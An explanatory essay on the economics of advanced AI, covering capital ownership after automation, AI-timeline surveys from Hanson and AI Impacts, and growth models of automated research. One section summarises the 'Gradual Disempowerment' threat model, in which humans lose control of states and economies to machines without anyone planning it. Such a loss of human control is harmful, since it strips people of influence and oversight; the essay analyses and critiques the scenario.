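Humans can become far less important to the economy while living better than ever, if they own part of its capital. They can get richer even as their share shrinks, as long as the economy grows faster than their share falls. Living standards fall only for people whose income grows more slowly than the prices of what they need.

Someone with modest savings might do well. If wealth grew with the economy and doubled every 18 months, $10,000 would become $80,000 in four and a half years, provided that the owner had something else to live on until then and had not invested in a firm that the machines put out of business. Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that even small holdings would probably pay for a comfortable retirement, and that most families own something. The company works on automating jobs, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also warns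 that people with almost no capital might live "dreary lives" on their wages, or even starve.

This could happen without the economy collapsing. The writer Calum Chace had argued that mass unemployment would destroy demand and force governments to act. Hanson replied in a blog post that an economy can do fine if average demand is high and growing, even if the median person's demand falls, since owners would buy what the poor no longer could. He added that this might be "ethically lamentable" and cause political problems, but that markets would keep working.

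People without capital would then depend on work that customers want humans to do, on charity or on the state. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing its returns. Either could support everyone in a rich machine economy, though a poor country with few data centres would have little machine income to tax. Both require governments to keep caring about people whose work they no longer need.

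### Control over decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments might stop caring about their citizens if they no longer need them. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions cannot run without them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reasons to educate people and to avoid provoking them. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of output and consumer spending about 70 per cent. Machines that replace people would weaken this influence even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

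Humans could lose control without anyone planning it. A company that requires human approval for each decision loses business to one that does not, and a country that keeps an all-human army risks falling behind its rivals. Parents and firms invest less in skills that machines may soon have, which makes people easier to replace. Elections might continue while machines drafted the laws, advised the politicians and explained the results to voters.

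Redistribution could add to the problem. If a government taxes machine companies and pays its citizens an income, they come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their people. The comparison only partly supports their argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a change in the source of revenue. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, whereas a fully automated state would not need them.

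Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy looks wealthy.

Caplan's wealthy owners would have more protection than people living on state payments, but only while courts and police enforced their property rights. Owners can also lose power without having their property confiscated. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Thompson and colleagues worry about the opposite outcome, in which the shareholders of AI firms gain overwhelming political power. Some humans would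 then still make the decisions, but the rest would be peripheral.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that their feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies respond to new technology with protest, regulation and conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. But they do not estimate how strong that influence would be compared with the opposition, and Jedlička does not show that the opposition would win.

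The timing of resistance matters because strikes, votes and disobedient soldiers have the most force while the economy and the state still need people. At that stage, however, wages may be rising and the danger may seem remote. Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced machines could provoke an upheaval before they arrive, which he calls a "social singularity".

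## The estimate of a century or more, 2012 to 2026

Hanson expected growth to explode once machines could do human jobs, but in 2012 he estimated that such machines were "at least a century" away. He asked AI researchers how far their fields had come and calculated the estimate from their answers by simple division.

### Dividing twenty years by the progress made

Hanson had worked on AI from 1985 to 1993, at the aerospace company Lockheed and then at NASA. In August 2012 he returned to UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, and the talks made him think about how far the field had come. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years AI had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, at least in the areas he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration. He asked a few others with twenty years in the field, and they roughly agreed.

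If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the whole journey takes 20/f years, and 20 of those have already passed:

years left = 20/f − 20

An answer of 5 per cent leaves 380 years, and 10 per cent leaves 180. Hanson's conclusion, "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries", was therefore more cautious than these figures required. A field would need to have covered about 17 per cent to have 100 years left.

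Hanson called this an outside view, but it is only partly one. Researchers can remember how much progress their field has made, but they have to guess how much a human-level machine requires in total, because nobody has built one.

He also wanted people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might pick out the areas that happened to do well. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves out any new line of research that might turn out to matter most.

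### The people Hanson asked

Hanson kept asking until 2017, at conferences, workshops and private events, and added the answers to his post. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) tabulates them. With the details from his post, they are:

| Year | Person and field | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few people at UAI | 5–10% | steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 5% | steady |
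| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | under 1% | no answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, natural language processing | 20% | no answer |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | already past human level | no answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | under 1% | faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese, early human vision | 5% | slower |
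| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden, no particular field | 5% | no answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley, big data | 5% | faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | no answer |

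Most answers fall between 5 and 10 per cent, but several don't fit the question. In constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, Faltings and Kautz thought programs had reached human level before the twenty years began. The AI researcher Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, a change that is hard to express as a percentage. Meese studies human rather than machine vision.

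The sample is also small and informal. Hanson asked people he met, some just after he had given a talk. Katja Grace, who leads surveys at the research group AI Impacts, noted in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015) that the answers matched his own published guess. She suggested that he might somehow inspire "modesty or agreement" in his audience.

The column on pace matters most for the forecast. In 2012 everyone said progress was steady. From 2014 onwards, six people commented on the pace, and four said it was rising. Three of those four dated the change to the last few years, after neural networks won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. The later answers therefore undermine the steady rate that Hanson extrapolated from the earlier ones.

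### Why a larger survey gave 36 years

In 2020 AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* recalculated the forecast using Hanson's division, then subtracted the years between each answer and 2020. The median for Hanson's sample was 372 years, which matches an answer of 5 per cent given in 2012 (400 − 20 − 8).

AI Impacts had put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016, asking how far their field had come since they started working in it. It extrapolated those answers too:

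| Respondents | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample, about 15 people | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field (8 people) | 142 | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years (38 people) | 86 | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, everyone (107 people) | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years (69 people) | 24 | 2044 |

Hanson had pointed out that he asked only people with at least 20 years' experience, and applying the same filter to the 2016 survey removes much of the gap. A researcher whose field had covered 12 per cent of the distance in 20 years would get an estimate of about 142 years, while one who had joined five years before the survey and thought the field had since covered 15 per cent would get 24.

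AI Impacts offers two explanations. Most of the progress may have been recent, so people with long careers average it with many slow years, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said progress was accelerating, which supports the first explanation. People asked for a percentage may also tend to name something like 10 or 15 whatever the period, which would give newcomers early dates because their answers cover fewer years.

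Experience does not explain the whole difference, because even the eight veterans' answers imply a much earlier date than Hanson's sample. Some of the rest may come from the choice of fields. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, but the 2016 survey does not. A survey of machine learning researchers will give too early a date if human-level AI needs separate breakthroughs in such areas, and Hanson's list will give too late a date if one method can advance many areas at once.

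AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median field reached human level. Hanson thought it would take longer, because a broadly capable machine probably needs human-level ability in most fields. But the answers of researchers who considered machine learning as a whole implied 32 years to human level, compared with 44 for those who considered a narrower field. AI Impacts points out that the estimate for the whole field should be the longer one if the field can reach human level only after its parts do.

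Direct questions about the date had produced much earlier answers than Hanson's. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median estimate of a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Grace had wondered whether the kind of question caused the gap, since people are often too optimistic when asked directly when a project will finish. The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers suggests that it was not the main cause, because the median respondent, asked directly, gave 40 years, which also leads to 2056. Since the two methods agreed in that group, much of the gap must come from whom Hanson asked and when.

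### How a rising pace changes the estimate

The division assumes a constant pace. Suppose instead that the pace grows at a continuous rate g, and that it had already been growing at that rate during the 20 years people were looking back on. The number of years left is then

T = ln[1 + (1/f − 1)(1 − e^(−20g))] / g

| Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at a constant pace | Pace grows 5% a year | Pace grows 10% a year |
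|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 83 | 45 |
| 5% | 380 | 51 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 | 38 | 22 |
| 20% | 80 | 25 | 15 |

At a constant pace of progress, the most pessimistic answer in the table implies a wait 25 times as long as the most optimistic. If the pace grows by 10 per cent a year, the wait is only three times as long. With any steady acceleration, the length of the wait depends much less on the progress made so far than on how fast the pace is growing.

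An answer of 5 per cent in 2012 implies a date of 2063 if the pace grows by 5 per cent a year, and 2041 if it grows by 10 per cent. These are close to the dates researchers gave when asked directly. If the pace was flat until 2012 and only then began to grow, the dates become about 2072 and 2049.

Hanson did ask about acceleration, and in 2012 people told him there was none. But they could easily have missed it. If a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in 20 years while its pace grows by 5 per cent a year, it covers 1.9 per cent in the first decade and 3.1 per cent in the second. Few people could remember two decades of research accurately enough to notice the difference, yet acceleration at that rate cuts the forecast from 380 years to 51. Grace raised another possibility, that people might expect steady exponential growth and not think of it as acceleration.

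At the constant pace, a field at 5 per cent in 2012 would have reached 8.5 per cent in 2026. The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the 2012 conference was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges thought that 27 per cent of its sentences were true and 8 per cent described something important. By the early 2020s, language models could write stories and solve problems nobody had trained them to handle. There is no agreed scale for the distance, but this progress in language seems larger than two or three percentage points. It is less obvious that robotic grasping has advanced faster than the constant pace.

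### Why a percentage can mislead

An investment illustrates the trouble with extrapolating a percentage. If $1,000 grows by 10 per cent a year, it takes about 48 years to cover a tenth of the distance to $1 million. Hanson's division would give another 436 years for the rest, but the investment reaches $1 million in about 24 more.

Inputs to AI research have grown like this. If the price of computing halves every two years, a dollar buys about a thousand times as much after 20 years. The researchers Hanson questioned were describing progress made under roughly these conditions. If the same conditions lasted another 372 years, the price would halve 186 more times, and a dollar would buy about 10^56 times as much computing.

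Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 10^23 operations. Multiplying that by 10^56 gives far more computing than conventional computers could do with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. Evolution produced human intelligence with much less. If more computing brings AI closer to human level at all, AI should therefore reach that level long before the straight line implies. Progress measured as a share of the distance would then have to speed up near the end.

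Comparing people with chimpanzees supports the same conclusion. A human brain is less than ten times the size of a chimpanzee's, but few people would say that a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities had come 90 per cent of the way to ours. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson himself attributed the difference to several modest improvements that took our ancestors past a threshold, after which they could accumulate knowledge through culture. He used this to argue that there is no single secret to intelligence, but his explanation also implies that small improvements can have very large effects once they reach a threshold.

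This objection is weaker if the real shortage is of ideas, as McCarthy thought in the 1970s. But Hanson has suggested that better hardware often allows researchers to find better algorithms, which would make the growth in computing central to his own forecast.

### Every task or every occupation

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, Grace led AI Impacts' survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, according to the organization's *FAQ*. Each time, the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded.

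AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked both versions of the question. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

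Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Researchers put it decades later:

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
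| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 date for tasks comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gave an even chance within 45 years. The 2016 date for occupations comes from a 120-year figure quoted in *Scientists in silico?* (2017). Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results for December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. It adds that the survey's authors do not know why the gap is so large.

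Some respondents may have misread the question about occupations and allowed decades for firms to buy and install the machines. AI Impacts told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, but the question is still easy to misread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, which is not in the definition.

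Hanson saw the gap as a reason to distrust direct questions about dates. In the 2019 interview, he recalled that researchers expected most people to lose their jobs in about twice the time it would take for computers to be able to do nearly everything. The survey asked when machines could be built to do the jobs, not when people would lose them, and the ratio in 2016 was closer to three, at 120 years against 45. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different researchers, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but two random groups should not differ this much about nearly the same event.

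Hanson explained it with construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details when they think about something distant and abstract. Someone who has spent 20 years on a hard problem knows the obstacles, so he put more trust in what such people say about their own field. His argument gives a reason to doubt the early dates for "every task", but less reason to trust his own method, because human-level ability in a field is also a distant and abstract idea.

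AI researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2022 typically answered "a century or more" when asked about occupations. Hanson's estimate seems eccentric mainly when compared with their date for tasks, which Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* has had far more publicity. He pooled the answers to both questions and found a median of 2073.

Since then both dates have moved closer. By December 2024, the date for occupations was 74 years away and the date for tasks 18. The date for occupations moved by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts recruited from twice as many conferences in 2023, which may explain some of the change. But such a large change in about a year suggests that respondents had only a rough idea of the date.

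The respondents may also be unrepresentative. For the latest survey, AI Impacts invited almost 20,000 researchers, and about 10 per cent replied. AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it used to find participants. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their dates do not reflect later developments in AI.

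The 2023 AI Impacts survey also asked respondents to assume that machines could do every task, and then to estimate the chance that technology would start improving dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. The typical respondent therefore expected a large speed-up eventually, but not straight away, so the survey's dates for capable machines are not dates for a singularity.

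### Past booms and small steps

One of Hanson's other reasons for expecting a long wait is personal. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about impressive new AI programs, concluded that machines would soon outthink people, and left for Silicon Valley to work on AI. He later decided that he had been badly wrong, because researchers had produced similar demonstrations in every decade since 1950.

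He told AI Impacts in 2019 that he saw nothing to set the current boom apart from earlier ones in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. He accepted that AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, was a large advance, but he thought computing had seen advances of that size before.

This is a fair warning against excitement about any one program. But it can't show that the present boom will end like the others, because the same false alarms could have occurred whether human-level AI was ten years away or three hundred. It is evidence about the present boom only if today's systems have similar abilities to the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute.

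Hanson's more substantial argument is that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with an occasional large one. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly after 1800. Similarly, in every academic field, the few most cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations.

For the same average wait, human-level AI is more likely to arrive very early if it depends on one large discovery than on many small ones. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or 14 per cent over thirty years. If it takes a hundred successive discoveries, each with an average wait of two years, the short and long waits largely even out. The total will nearly always be between 140 and 260 years, and the chance of finishing within thirty is practically zero.

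Small steps therefore narrow the range around an estimate, but they are not evidence that the estimate is right. If the true average is 40 years, a wait of 200 years is practically impossible by the same reasoning. Hanson said that researchers can roughly tell they are not close to the goal, and he based this on the judgement of people with long experience in the field.

### The bet and the date of 2150

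In May 2015 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said he expected machines to show common sense within a decade. Calum Chace quoted him in a book about automation. In a 2016 review of the book, Hanson offered to bet Chace $5,000 against $100 that "full human level common sense AI" would not arrive within ten years. The review does not record that Chace accepted.

At those odds, Hanson would expect to gain only if he put the chance below 2 per cent. A 1 in 200 chance each year adds up to almost 5 per cent over a decade, so even someone who expected an average wait of two centuries should not have offered the bet, unless he also expected progress to come in small steps. The ten years run out in 2026. If Chace had accepted, the two would now have to agree on what counts as full human-level common sense, because the offer included no test or judge.

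Hanson was later asked by what year he was 50 per cent confident that a machine would match or exceed most people in every intellectual domain, and he answered roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" that it would not happen in the next thirty years and again offered to bet. His answer is undated, but he probably wrote it between January 2021, when the image generator DALL-E appeared, and November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, or soon afterwards. He mentioned GPT-3 and DALL-E as current news and did not mention ChatGPT.

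The date of 2150 is earlier than his survey implies, since answers of 5 to 10 per cent, counted from 2012, give a date between 2192 and 2392. One possible reason is that the survey did not cover whole brain emulation, which he thought slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. But 2150 is 75 years later than the transition he had predicted from past growth modes.

He based the 2150 estimate on income. He argued that far more income goes to human workers than to machines, more to machines than to computers, and more to computers than to AI. AI's share had long been very small and was rising very slowly. He thought people should start worrying about being displaced once that share became large.

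Income has an advantage over demonstrations because customers pay for what a system can do for them, not for how impressive it looks. But we can infer little about the date from a small share unless we also know how fast it is growing. If AI earned a thousandth of what everything else earned, and that ratio doubled every year, AI would earn as much as everything else within ten years. If the ratio grew by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 72 years. Income may also lag behind ability, particularly if Hanson is right that machines could overtake people in many jobs at about the same time.

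### Ninety-five earlier predictions

People who predict the date of human-level AI have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s. They found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI and assigned each a single median year.

The experts disagreed widely. As a group, their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that forecasters predict its arrival just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

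This supports Hanson's distrust of researchers who simply name a date, but it does not make his alternative reliable, and a confident forecast of 2150 has no better record than one of 2040. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the task is unsuited to good expert judgement, and Hanson's question also requires experts to judge how much work remains. They used his growth-mode forecast as an example of a model that is hard to check because its assumptions are hard to identify.

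In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers put the date when machines can do every task at 2042, which was 18 years away and within the range that forecasters have favoured for decades. If researchers had kept predicting a date about 20 years away, it would have become a year later every year. But the date moved earlier, from 2061 to 2042, between 2016 and 2024. That is evidence that researchers changed their minds in response to something, and most of the change came after 2022.

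## Growth models with automated work and research, 2017 to 2026

Machines that could do every task would not necessarily cause explosive growth, and economists have used models to study the conditions under which they would. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2025), Trammell and Korinek reviewed these models and distinguished between automating production and automating research. Automating all production raises growth dramatically in a wide range of models. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not cause it alone, because discoveries get harder to make.

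### The equation for ideas

Many models of automated research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, R is the research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

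growth rate of A = δR^λ / A^β

As technology advances, its growth rate falls unless research effort rises enough. Each time the level of technology, A, doubles, research effort, R, has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep the rate constant.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in industries from farming to semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) takes from this work a λ/β value of about 0.32 for productivity in the whole US economy. At that value, each doubling of productivity requires nearly nine times as much research effort to keep growth steady.

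The United States has kept its growth fairly steady by employing ever more researchers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly as population growth slows. He therefore considers stagnation plausible this century, as well as explosive growth.

### When automated research accelerates

Suppose AI systems do all the research into AI software, using a fixed stock of computers C. Let A now stand for the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. Ord shows what follows when R = CA goes into Jones's equation:

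growth rate of A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

Doubling A doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, the larger workforce exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and the growth rate stays constant.

In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

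| β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 19% shorter | 4.7 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.3 | 23% longer | 30 years |

The equation reaches infinity after about 5.3 years if β is 0.7, but if β is 1.3, the automated researchers keep improving the software forever at an ever slower rate.

AI software seems to be close to the dividing line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts λ/β for AI algorithms at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The research group Forethought, in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, gave about even odds that software improvements could sustain an acceleration on their own, and put the odds at 65 per cent for better chip technology and 80 per cent for the production of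 more chips. These odds are judgements supported by qualitative arguments.

Even a good estimate of λ from past research might not hold for automated research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful parts, do them simultaneously and combine the results. In the standard equation, doubling the workforce always has the same proportional effect, whether from a thousand to two thousand or from a billion to two billion. The article still concludes that a technological explosion is probable once machines do the research.

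### Adding the rest of the economy

If machines also do other work, economic output can pay for more machines and more research. Davidson thinks this could restore the feedback loop that slower population growth broke, with AI systems in place of additional people.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the condition from an equation for output, Y = AK^k, where K includes machine workers and k measures how strongly output responds to them. Suppose output rises by 1 per cent and the economy invests a constant share of it:

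1. The stock of machines and other capital also rises by 1 per cent, which adds k per cent to output.
2. Research effort rises by 1 per cent, which eventually adds about 0.32 per cent to technology and therefore to output.
3. Growth accelerates if these gains add up to more than the original 1 per cent, so k has to be above 0.68.

If doubling every machine, building and worker doubles output, k is 1 and the economy easily passes the test. It would also pass with Hanson's more cautious exponents, which add up to 0.77. His model gave steady growth because he fixed the rate of technological progress in advance.

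Erdil and Besiroglu also show how explosive growth could occur without technological progress. In their calculation, the economy grows by more than 30 per cent a year if the hardware for one AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of income saved. They estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which would take about $15,000 of hardware at 2023 prices. People would then have to save about 20 per cent of their income, a rate that Western countries have reached in the past. But if the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the lower end of the range Restrepo uses, people would have to save all their income. The argument would then depend on cheaper hardware or more efficient software.

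Their third argument is that machines might take over many tasks within a few years. Output could then surge even if growth slowed again afterwards.

### Probabilities and objections

Davidson asked how likely explosive growth, above 30 per cent a year, was by 2100. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance at 30 per cent if sufficiently advanced AI was developed. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) instead reports that he gave a chance above 30 per cent that human-level AI would arrive in time for such growth. If both accounts are right, the overall chance is around one in ten. Davidson called explosive growth "plausible but far from certain".

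His estimate was much higher than those of most economists. In the expert survey he used, every respondent thought it 90 per cent likely that output per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. But the organisers showed respondents only 20th-century growth data, did not mention advanced AI, and did not ask about outcomes with less than a 10 per cent chance.

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. They considered regulation a serious objection because governments could limit both the development and the use of AI. But they thought regulation would have to be global and lasting to prevent explosive growth, even as the incentives to abandon it grew and the cost of training AI fell.

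They found objections about physical limits and scarce resources too vague. Energy and land must limit growth eventually, but anyone who objects to a tenfold rise in the growth rate has to show that the limit applies before growth becomes that fast. They also thought that people who expect customers to reject machine-made goods often fail to imagine AI that can flexibly replace human workers. Still, their main reasons for doubt included scarce land, energy and capital, the pace of automation, and the uncertain value of superhuman abilities.

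The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) called both reviews useful thought experiments with limited methods. Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this criticism because they apply growth models to conditions that no economy has experienced. The models are better for identifying which assumptions produce explosive growth than for estimating its probability.

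### Bottleneck tasks

The equations so far treat work as a single quantity that machines can increasingly supply, but real work consists of many tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that activities whose productivity barely rises, such as live music, become relatively more expensive as productivity grows elsewhere. Automation can therefore make the remaining human tasks a larger share of total spending.

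Suppose a product takes ten hours of human work, one hour on each of ten essential tasks. Machines then take over some of the tasks at almost no cost, and the workers move to the rest.

| Tasks done by machines | Human work per product | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 hours | 1 |
| 50% | 5 hours | 2 |
| 90% | 1 hour | 10 |
| 99% | 6 minutes | 100 |
| 100% | none | limited only by machines and materials |

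A tenfold rise in output is modest compared with what the models of full automation allow. Spread over 30 years, it amounts to growth of 8 per cent a year. Growth then stops unless people get faster at the tenth task, even if machines become a million times faster at the other nine. Once machines can do the tenth task too, the economy can expand as fast as it can build machines and find materials.

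The example assumes that no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Many growth models instead use the Cobb–Douglas formula, which allows this substitution. If machine work on 90 per cent of tasks increased a millionfold and human work on the rest stayed the same, output under that formula would rise about 250,000-fold. How easily one task can replace another therefore matters as much as the share of tasks that machines can do.

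In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones cites computers as evidence of bottlenecks. A desktop computer user now has 100 million times as many transistors as a user in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because computers took over only some tasks. Even under the Cobb–Douglas formula, a hundred-million-fold improvement in 5 per cent of tasks would multiply output by only 2.5.

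Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model with bottlenecks to the history of automation. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gives the main results. In the model, growth accelerates for 75 years, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. That adds about half a percentage point a year to growth.

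Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones's fastest scenario, in which everything improves as quickly as computer chips have. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks machines will take over tasks sooner than Jones does. Bottlenecks slow growth in either case, but only while there are essential tasks that machines cannot do.

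Research can have bottlenecks too. Benjamin Jones (2025) found that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. A program might propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but trials in patients would still take months to show whether any of them worked.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) applies the bottleneck model to AI research itself. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading developer of OpenAI's early language models. The paper calls this implausible and separates AI's efficiency, or how much research a given amount of computing yields on tasks AI can already do, from its capability, or the share of research tasks it can do. Greater efficiency is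 like having more students, who may still be unable to do what Radford does. Ord likewise points out that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards them as a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### A threshold of 13 per cent

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, April 2026) presents a model that links several research sectors with the production of goods and gives a surprisingly low threshold for explosive growth. Better software and chips make AI workers cheaper, AI workers help improve both, and higher output pays for more research and more machines.

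The condition for explosive growth depends on three quantities: labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each research sector, and the share of tasks that machines perform in each sector. The four economists took the difficulty of finding ideas from earlier studies, including the one by Bloom and colleagues. They summarise the results in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*:

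- If machines take over the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive at 13 per cent.
- At 8 per cent, the long-run growth rate doubles.
- Automating a task in chip research has several times as much effect as automating one in the production of final goods.
- If AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, output reaches infinity within six years.

The threshold in the model of Davidson and colleagues is low largely because research makes chips and software much better, so each dollar spent on machine workers buys more work every year. In a simpler economy with no such progress, where labour earns two-thirds of income and λ/β is 0.32, the threshold is much higher, and machines would have to do about 68 per cent of tasks.

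The 13 per cent threshold also assumes the Cobb–Douglas formula, which rules out severe bottlenecks. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker would add less as AI workers became abundant, and growth could fade. Davidson and colleagues, who say they consider bottlenecks important, show that growth can still become explosive if machines take over new tasks fast enough to offset this. The threshold therefore does not apply to an economy with bottlenecks, and even without them, an economy just above it might take many decades to reach very fast growth.

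### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that these growth assumptions lack adequate support. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and finds the defences by the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom insufficient. He cites bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvements in performance, as in chess.

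The growth models already include the difficulty of finding ideas, and some include bottlenecks. In these models, either obstacle can stop explosive growth but doesn't necessarily do so. Physical limits rule out infinite growth, but they allow a very large improvement before growth reaches them.

The argument from linear improvement depends on how one measures performance. Chess ratings are designed so that each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, which means that linear progress in rating points is exponential progress in odds. Cunningham and colleagues note that the choice of scale for AI capability does not affect the strength of the feedback loop. That strength depends on how much extra research a more capable system contributes, which a chess rating does not measure.

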